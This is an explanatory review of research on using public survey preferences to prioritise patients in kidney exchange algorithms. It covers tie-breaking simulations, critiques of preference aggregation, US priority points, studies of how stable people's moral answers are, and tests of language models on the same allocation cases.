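| 30 | 5 a day | none | 63.2% | 0.103 | 0.132 |
| 70 | 1 a month | none | 56.1% | 0.070 | 0.089 |
| 30 | 5 a day | skin cancer in remission | 43.5% | 0.036 | 0.038 |
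| 70 | 1 a month | skin cancer in remission | 36.3% | 0.024 | 0.026 |
| 70 | 5 a day | none | 23.6% | 0.011 | 0.012 |
| 70 | 5 a day | skin cancer in remission | 6.4% | 0.003 | 0.003 |

In the feature-based model, each drawback multiplies the score by a fixed factor. Heavy drinking multiplies it by 0.132 and cancer by 0.291, so a young patient who drinks heavily and has cancer scores 0.132 × 0.291, or 0.038. Being 70 lowers the score most, multiplying it by 0.089. (The paper's table appears to misalign this column, listing scores by profile number beside rows sorted by rank. The scores multiply correctly only if each is matched to the profile with that number, as they are here.) Both methods rank the patients in the same order.

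Because every respondent judged every pair, the direct scores must also rank the patients in the same order as the simple percentages. The model also estimates how far apart the patients are, but these distances are easy to misread. A score of 0.236 means that a respondent would choose the top patient over the second about 81% of the time. Freedman and colleagues point out that this does not make saving the top patient worth more than four times as much as saving the second.

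### Using the scores only to break ties

The algorithm works in two steps:

1. It treats every transplant as worth the same and finds the largest number of patients who can receive a kidney, called Q.
2. It searches again for the plan with the highest total of patient scores, considering only plans that reach at least Q patients.

In both steps, no pair can take part in more than one cycle. In the three-pair example, Q is 2. Suppose the patient in pair 1 is a 30-year-old light drinker with cancer in remission, and the patient in pair 3 is a 70-year-old light drinker with no other health problem. The patient in pair 2 gets a kidney in either plan, so the algorithm compares 0.236 for the patient in pair 1 with 0.070 for the patient in pair 3, and chooses the exchange between pairs 1 and 2.

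The paper's other example has four pairs and no tie. One pair can join either a three-way swap or a two-way swap, and the algorithm must choose the three-way swap. It would do this even if the patient left out had the highest score and the other two patients in the three-way swap had the lowest.

The researchers stopped there because their survey never asked people to weigh numbers, such as whether two patients of the most popular kind should come before three of the next. This choice fits the evidence, but it also settles a moral question in advance. The algorithm can never choose the plan in Conitzer's shortlist example, which gives up one transplant to reach several very young patients.

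### What changed in the simulation

Freedman and colleagues then compared this algorithm with a standard one that breaks ties arbitrarily. Each simulated day, some pairs joined the pool, others left, and the algorithm matched whomever it could. Real matches often fail because a late test shows incompatibility or a surgeon rejects the organ, so each simulated match had a 50% chance of going ahead. They modeled the pool on the US national exchange where they could and otherwise on the general population. They ran 20 five-year simulations of each algorithm.

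Both algorithms matched about 61.7% of pairs. The totals could have differed, because whom an algorithm matches now affects who is left to match later. The standard algorithm matched every kind of patient about 62% of the time, while the new one's tie-breaking led it to match the top kind nearly twice as often as the bottom kind.

Nearly all of the effect fell on pairs with hard-to-match blood types. A patient with type O blood can take a kidney only from a type O donor, and a donor with type AB can give only to a type AB patient. Pairs with either problem compete for a small number of possible swaps. Among these pairs, high-scoring patients were matched substantially more often and low-scoring patients less often. Both algorithms matched the remaining pairs at roughly the same high rates. A history of heavy drinking could therefore keep a type O patient from getting a transplant but would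 make little difference to a patient with an easy-to-match blood type. The survey did not ask people whether they would accept this difference, and the researchers take no position on whether it counts for or against using the scores.

In a further experiment, they kept the order of the patients but made the gaps between scores tiny and equal, running from 1 down to 0.993. The algorithm matched almost the same proportions of each kind of patient, as one would expect if most ties are between one patient and another, as in the three-pair example. Other scores with the same order also made little difference. This is reassuring for the method, since a survey can get the order right more easily than the exact scores. But the result depends on using scores only to break ties. If an exchange weighed scores against the number of patients matched, one top patient would outweigh four of the second-ranked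 kind under the original scores, while any two patients would outweigh one under the nearly equal scores.

The simulation is good evidence about what such a rule would do, and Freedman and colleagues expect the pattern to hold in real exchanges. But they advise against using these particular scores. Mechanical Turk workers may not represent the public, and respondents had no expert to tell them, for example, how dangerous skin cancer in remission is. Patients, donors, surgeons and hospital staff had no part in setting the scores. For a real exchange, the researchers would want to involve all these groups and allow more possible values for each feature. They claim only to have shown that there is no fundamental technical obstacle.

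### Sampling from different people's preferences

A single list of scores always favors the same kind of patient, even though respondents disagreed. *Aligning with Heterogeneous Preferences for Kidney Exchange* (Freedman, 2020) uses the same survey answers to estimate how much the weights people put on age, drinking and cancer vary across the population. It does this with a kind of model that economists use to predict demand when customers have different tastes.

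Whenever a new pair enters the simulated exchange, the algorithm randomly draws one set of weights from this estimated range and uses it to score each patient who could receive a kidney from that pair's donor. The weights are a sample of public opinion, not the donor's own views. The algorithm still maximizes the number of transplants. Most draws give the young light drinker without cancer the highest score, but an unusual draw may rank someone else first.

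Freedman compared the algorithms by each recipient's place in the ranking drawn for that donor, from 1 for the most preferred kind of patient to 8 for the least. Over 50 five-year simulations, the median rank was 3.24 with varied preferences, 3.66 with the single list and 4.06 with equal weights. All three matched about 62% of patients. Varied preferences gave the top kind of patient a smaller advantage than the single list did, and gave the bottom kind a smaller disadvantage.

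The better rank is weak evidence that the method serves people's preferences, because the algorithm is scored against the same randomly drawn preferences it follows. An algorithm that follows a different list will almost inevitably score worse. Fairness to minority opinions is a more convincing argument for the method. It resembles picking a person at random and following their values, except that it draws again for each pair, so a minority view decides some cases and no single draw decides them all. The drawback is that two patients with identical features may fare differently because of a draw.

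### Whether preferences should decide

Both versions assume that an exchange should follow what people prefer. Rogowski and John (2024), in *Preferences as fairness judgments*, challenge a similar assumption about decisions on which treatments public health insurance should cover. They do not discuss kidney exchange, but much of their argument applies to it.

They point out that a judgment can be popular without being justified, and that people's stated preferences may discriminate unfairly, for example against people with disabilities. The average of many preferences may also match nobody's view. More fundamentally, they argue that adding up preferences cannot determine what is fair. On their view, a fair way to divide scarce care is to follow rules that the people subject to them could accept. A rule can satisfy many people's preferences and still fail to respect a patient who loses out.

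Freedman's sampling addresses the complaint about averages, since each draw is meant to resemble a view that someone might hold. The first survey gives some protection against discrimination, because the team left out features that more people rejected than accepted. But this filter also relies on counting opinions, so it would let through any prejudice that most people share.

The argument about acceptable rules is harder to answer. Rogowski and John expect agreement on a rule to become less likely the more it disadvantages particular groups, and in the simulation, the rule disadvantaged low-scoring patients with hard-to-match blood types. Those patients might prefer a lottery, which would give tied patients an equal chance. Survey respondents had to select one patient from every pair, so those who thought both had an equal claim could not ask for a lottery.

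Surveys can still be useful despite this objection. Rogowski and John would have representatives of the affected groups deliberate about how much weight each consideration should get, then use surveys to check the result. Freedman and colleagues also want those groups involved, so the two sides now disagree mainly about whether survey answers should set the weights or only test them. Involving more groups would not by itself produce agreement. An earlier study of transplant priorities, *Who should be prioritized for renal transplantation?*, found that health professionals cared more than patients did about prioritizing people with dependents, and less about close tissue matches.

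### Priority rules in the United States

No exchange appears to have adopted the survey's scores. The US national exchange uses points set by the Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN), which makes the country's transplant rules. According to OPTN's *Revising Priority Points in Kidney Paired Donation Program* (2019), each possible transplant starts with 100 points and can earn more, including:

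| Reason | Extra points |
|---|---|
| Patient's antibodies make a match difficult | up to 2,000, on a sliding scale |
| Patient's own donor has blood type AB | 500 |
| Patient has previously donated an organ | 150 |
| Patient was under 18 at registration | 100 |
| Patient has blood type O | 100 |
| Time in the exchange | 0.07 a day, or about 26 a year |
| Patient's donor gave a kidney but the patient never received one in return | 1,000,000 |

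Patients neither gain nor lose points for drinking or having cancer, and age affects points only for children. Most of the large point awards compensate patients for being hard to match. The survey's scores would instead be used mainly to choose which hard-to-match patients to favor.

The size of the points matters more here than in the team's simulation, because the national algorithm chooses the set of swaps with the highest total and has no separate requirement to maximize transplants. A two-way swap that includes a patient with the highest antibody level earns at least 2,200 points, so it can outscore a three-way swap among patients who are easier to match. OPTN's rules thus allow fewer transplants for the sake of giving some patients priority, a tradeoff that Freedman and colleagues thought their survey could not support.

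Freedman and colleagues write that the weights in most exchanges are often opaque and set ad hoc by committee. This seems partly unfair to the national exchange, because OPTN publishes every value and invited public comment on the proposal in 2015. But the policy notice doesn't explain why a prior organ donor should get 150 points and a child 100, and a survey could at least test whether the public agrees. The points took effect in October 2019. OPTN's *Policies*, a list of rule changes updated in November 2025, includes later revisions to other kidney exchange rules but none to the points.

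## Repeated surveys and interviews that tested the method

The patient scores in the simulated exchange came from people who each answered one short survey. Anyone who relies on these scores assumes that the respondents would answer the same way next week and that a sum of weighted features describes how they decide. Since 2020 the team has tested both assumptions and found that neither is completely true.

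### Fake feedback and coin flips

*Artificial Artificial Intelligence* (Chan, Doyle and colleagues, 2020) reports an early test of whether people choose differently after reading an assessment of their own priorities. The assessment supposedly came from an AI model but was random. In every choice, participants decided whether a kidney should go to a patient who would live longer with it or to one who had more dependents. In one study, 91 people made ten choices, read the assessment and made the same ten choices again. The assessment had no detectable effect on their choices.

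The researchers then ran a study with 322 new participants in which the verdict came before the choices. Those who read that they cared more about life expectancy favored the longer-lived patient 56% of the time, against 45% for people who saw no verdict. The difference just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.056). In a final study with 369 people, the figures were 45% with the AI verdict and 40% without one, a difference that could easily be chance. But when the same verdict was said to come from "expert psychologists", the figure rose to 60%, a clear effect. Telling people that they cared more about dependents made no detectable difference in any of the studies.

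There is thus weak evidence that people defer to an AI's account of their values, and better evidence that they defer to an expert's. Either tendency would complicate the grant's second goal, because a program that shows people a model of their own judgment might change that judgment.

A survey can also misrepresent people's views by leaving out an option. The original kidney survey made respondents pick one patient from every pair. In *Indecision Modeling* (2020), McElfresh, Chan and colleagues let 62 people choose a coin flip instead, while another 60 had to pick a patient. The first group chose the coin flip in 275 of its 930 answers, or 30%.

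Many people who would flip a coin between two patients apparently lean towards one of them but would rather not decide on that basis. Researchers often assume instead that these people see no difference between the patients and would choose at random if they had to choose. If so, splitting the coin flips evenly between the patients should reproduce the results of the group that had no coin option. An even split gives the more popular patients 77% of the votes, but they got 83% in that group. Leaving the coin flips out gives 89%, which is too high. If the two groups were otherwise alike, about 71% of the votes that would have been coin flips went to the more popular patient when there was no coin option.

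McElfresh and colleagues describe two patients who are identical except that one has three drinks a week and the other has four. Participants who had to choose overwhelmingly favored the lighter drinker, but most preferred a coin flip when that was an option. A Bradley-Terry model fitted to the forced choices would give the two patients widely different scores.

A larger study, with 132 people in each group, compared five explanations for coin flips. The patients might be too similar, too different, both deserving or both undeserving, or each might be better in some respects. The researchers turned each explanation into a formula. For similarity, let u(A) and u(B) be the values that a person places on the two patients. Choosing A gets a score of u(A) − u(B), choosing B gets u(B) − u(A), and flipping a coin gets a constant, λ. Then

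P(answer) = e^(score of that answer) / (sum of e^score over all three answers)

With λ set to 1, this person flips a coin 58% of the time when the patients have equal value and 27% of the time when their values differ by two points.

Of the 106 people who flipped a coin at least once, the similarity formula fitted 29 best, and the formula for two deserving patients fitted 22 best. A neural network, whose fit does not explain their choices, fitted 30 best. The researchers had only 20 answers per person to fit each formula, so the best fit for any one person is uncertain, but no single explanation seems to cover everyone.

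### Asking the same people again

Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, tested whether people give the same answer when they see the same question again. They recruited 30 people for one study and 82 for another, and asked each to judge 60 pairs of patients in each of up to ten sessions over two weeks. Six pairs came back in every session, with the patients and features reshuffled so that people would be less likely to recognize them. Many participants missed sessions, and the analysis covers the 19 and 52 people who gave at least half of the answers. (A later paper by the team describes both groups as smaller than 50, which is slightly off.)

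*Response stability* is the share of times a person gives their own most frequent answer. Someone who sees a pair ten times and picks the same patient eight times is 80% stable. A survey that asked this person only once would have a one-in-five chance of recording the answer they usually reject. The measure slightly overstates consistency, since someone who tossed a coin every time would still score about 62% on average over ten repeats.

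In the larger study, people gave their usual answer at least 99% of the time on the three pairs with an obvious answer. On the three divisive pairs, they gave it 86% to 88% of the time on average. Only one pair in the smaller study really divided people, and the average there was 90%. By these averages, people departed from their usual answer in divisive cases 10% to 14% of the time, but the paper's abstract gives a range of 10% to 18%. Individuals varied widely. Only 5 of the 52 people were perfectly stable on all six pairs, and some split their answers to a divisive pair evenly.

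People changed their answers more often when the two patients were close by the person's own priorities, which the researchers estimated from that person's other choices. This predicted changes better than the number of differences between the patients, since people were 99% stable on one pair that differed in all five features. Haste does not seem to be the main cause, because people took longer over the answers that departed from their usual one. For one pair, those answers took 13.7 seconds on average, against 9.1 for the usual answer.

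This is a problem for the method because a model has to learn the exact weight a person gives each feature from close calls, where answers are least reliable. Easy cases show little about how someone trades one feature against another.

If people waver at random, most of the wavering averages out in a score pooled from hundreds of respondents, like the one in the kidney simulation. It can still matter when opinion is almost evenly split, as it was for one pair of patients where 53% of answers favored one of them. It also matters more in a program that models a single surgeon, because there are no other respondents to average over.

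Boerstler and colleagues also trained a separate model on each session's answers and checked how often two models of the same person picked the same patient, across every possible pair of patients. In the larger study they agreed 80% of the time, only slightly more than the 73% for models of two different people. Some disagreement is expected even if a person's rule never changes, because 60 answers are too few to determine anyone's rule exactly. Models of an imaginary person who always followed one fixed ranking of features agreed only 89% of the time. That leaves about nine percentage points to explain, some of which could come from people whose rules are steady but harder to learn.

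### Unstable answers and unstable decision models

In *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025), Keswani, Cousins and colleagues ran a similar study with 404 people, who completed three to five sessions about two days apart. Patients now had eight features, and six pairs of patients appeared twice in every session. People departed from their usual answer 6% to 20% of the time on average, and more often when the pair involved more trade-offs. The 404 were a third of the 1,227 people who had passed the attention checks. If people who return for at least three sessions are more diligent than those who drop out, the general public may answer less consistently.

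A person can change answers without changing priorities. Someone who always cares most about dependents and then about years of life gained may pick one patient on Monday and the other on Thursday if the two are almost equal on those two measures. Another person may care most about dependents one week and waiting time the next, yet give the same answer both times because both considerations favor the same patient.

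To detect changes in priorities, Keswani and colleagues fitted a model to each session's answers. They then compared the predictions of different sessions' models on 10,000 random pairs:

model stability = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If two models agree on 85% of pairs and would agree on 50% by chance, model stability is 0.35/0.50, or 0.7. The researchers split participants at the median on each measure, which produced four groups:

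| Answers | Decision model | People | Pattern over the sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable | Stable | 147 | Began with a fairly simple rule and simplified it |
| Stable | Unstable | 49 | Began with a more complicated rule and simplified it |
| Unstable | Stable | 55 | Kept using many features, with little change |
| Unstable | Unstable | 153 | Kept using many features and kept changing their importance |

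A median split puts about half of the people in the unstable category on each measure, so the group sizes don't measure how common instability is. The two measures also overlap, because erratic answers make the models erratic too.

Instability made people harder to predict. Neural networks trained on one person's answers had an error rate 16 percentage points higher for people who were unstable on both measures than for people who were stable on both. The gap was 5 points for a version of the language model GPT-2 trained on everyone's pooled answers, although that model made more errors overall. The individual models also tended to become less accurate over time after training for people who were unstable on both measures. Some of this error is unavoidable because no model can reliably predict an answer that could go either way.

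How a designer should treat a changed answer depends on why it changed, and the designer cannot tell that from the choice alone. Someone might weigh six features in the first session and only two in the last. They may have grown tired and stopped reading, in which case the early answers are more trustworthy. Or practice may have taught them what they care about, which would make the late answers better. The recorded choices could be identical in both cases. A program that aims for idealized judgment still faces this problem, because it can correct for tiredness only if it can identify which answers came from tired people.

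Keswani and colleagues conclude that researchers need people's reasons as well as their choices. Yet people do not always describe their decisions accurately. Participants who finished all five sessions rated how much each feature had influenced them. The ratings matched choices worst among people with stable answers, who tended to report using more features than they actually used. When participants ranked the features instead, the match with their choices did not differ significantly between groups.

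### Twenty interviews

Keswani and colleagues interviewed 20 members of the US public, asking them to imagine joining a hospital committee that was writing rules for kidney allocation. Each person discussed which features should count, then chose between patients in three pairs and explained why. Two of the pairs came from the survey by Boerstler and colleagues, so the results can be roughly compared. In one pair, patient A would gain 25 years of life and had two dependents. Patient B would gain 20 years and had one dependent, but had waited two years longer and could work more hours. Fourteen of the 20 interviewees chose A, as did 63% of the survey answers. In the other pair, the figures were 12 of 20 and 53%.

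Ten interviewees used thresholds or other rules that a weighted sum cannot express. One considered only whether a patient had dependents, not how many, because he or she thought the suffering would be enormous whether one child or two might lose a parent. In a weighted sum, a second dependent must add as much as the first. Several people counted waiting time only once it reached about five years, because the interviewer had told them that patients on dialysis live five to ten years on average. Others let one feature change the importance of another, for example by counting dependents only if the patient was young enough to have small children.

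Each feature in the original kidney survey had only two values, so thresholds could not have caused problems there, but they matter for the more detailed surveys that a real exchange would need.

The interviews also help explain why people count drinking against a patient, which the original survey left open. Some interviewees considered whether the patient would take care of the new organ. Others thought a patient who had ignored warnings bore some responsibility.

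Four people changed their minds as they talked. One first said that the hours a patient could work should not matter, then began to use them as a sign of quality of life after the transplant. A repeated survey would have recorded the inconsistency but not the reason for it. Six people lacked confidence in their judgments, and some said that more information could change them. This fits the survey finding that people waver when the choice is close. Interviewees decided quickly when every feature they cared about favored the same patient, and survey answers hardly ever changed in such cases.

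Twenty people are too few to show how common any of these habits are, and people who have to give reasons may make them up. When the interviewers described five ways of deciding, many people said that giving each feature a weight came closest to their own. They could not state the precise weights, which offers some support for leaving the weights to a machine, as the hybrid approach does.

Thirteen interviewees thought AI could be useful in kidney allocation, and 17 wanted caution and significant human oversight. One hoped that following a computer's answer would bring less guilt, while others feared decisions without empathy. In the surveys by Kramer and colleagues, however, promising a human override made no significant difference. People may ask for oversight when an interviewer invites them to discuss it, but give it little weight in a quick survey answer.

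### Models that process each feature first

The team responded to the interviews with a model that allows for such rules. Cousins, Keswani and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Cognitively-Faithful Decision-Making Models to Improve AI Alignment*, split the decision into two stages. The model first converts each of a patient's features into points, using a curve that it learns from one person's choices. One dependent and three dependents can therefore earn the same number of points. It then adds up each patient's points and compares the totals:

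P(A over B) = σ(Σ hᵢ(Aᵢ) − Σ hᵢ(Bᵢ))

Here Aᵢ is patient A's value on feature i, hᵢ is the curve for that feature, and σ turns the difference in points into a probability. If every curve is a straight line, the result is an ordinary weighted sum. The curve for one feature can also depend on the value of another.

Cousins and colleagues tested the model on simulated people whose decision rules the researchers had written. One simulated person gave a point to any patient with dependents, a point to any patient who had waited more than six years, and a point to whichever patient would gain more years of life, with some random noise. The model recovered the jumps at one dependent and at six years. Across five simulated people, it predicted 89% of choices, compared with 85% for a standard weighted-sum model. The advantage almost disappeared with real people. On data from two groups in the earlier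 stability studies, the new model predicted 90% of choices in both, while the weighted-sum model predicted 90% in the group of 15 participants and 89% in the group of 40.

The main gain is therefore a more detailed explanation. For one participant, the curves showed that having any dependents mattered much more than the number of dependents, and that years of life gained mattered only for patients without dependents. Interviewees described rules of this kind. But if a weighted sum predicts nearly the same choices, the choices are weak evidence that the curves describe how the person thinks. Researchers can check the curves against a known rule only for the simulated people. They could show a real person the curves and ask whether the person agrees.

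The tested version also cannot represent how several people in the interviews ignored waiting time when the patients' waits differed by only a couple of years. The model gives each patient points separately, so if a two-year gap never counted, a ten-year gap, which is five two-year gaps, could not count either. The model also assumes that a person's rule stays the same, so it does not solve the problem of changing preferences.

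### Language models given the same cases

In *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025), Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues tested nine language models, including GPT-4o, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on cases from the team's earlier studies. Newer models have since overtaken all nine, so the results may not hold for current ones.

The models agreed with people about the top two and the bottom two of the eight patients from the original survey, but differed over trade-offs. People generally put age ahead of drinking, while many models did the reverse. Some models decided every case by a single feature, and both DeepSeek models always chose the younger patient, whatever that patient's health or drinking habits.

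The models also disagreed much less than people did. Over 14 pairs, people went against the majority 17% of the time, while the models did so between 0.2% and 6% of the time. The models rarely chose a coin flip when the researchers offered one, and rewording the option did not change this much. The comparison may seem unfair because it sets many different people against repeated answers from one system. Dickerson and colleagues reply that this matches how people would use such a system in practice. That is reasonable, but the human figure probably mixes real disagreement between people with the wavering within individuals that the repeated surveys found, and a designer might want a model to reflect only the disagreement.

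Fine-tuning, which here meant further training on human choices, made the models' choices more like people's. The researchers trained four smaller models on 3,960 choices by 132 people and tested them on other choices by the same people. The best model's accuracy rose from 58% to 77%. A decision tree, a much simpler program, scored 78% after training on the same choices, so the language model's broader knowledge gave it no advantage here.

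Fine-tuning also taught the models to flip coins, but often in the wrong cases. More than 60% of their coin flips were in cases where the person had chosen a patient, and they flipped a coin in fewer than a quarter of the cases where the person had. A model trained on pooled answers may always make these errors, because people flip coins for different reasons.
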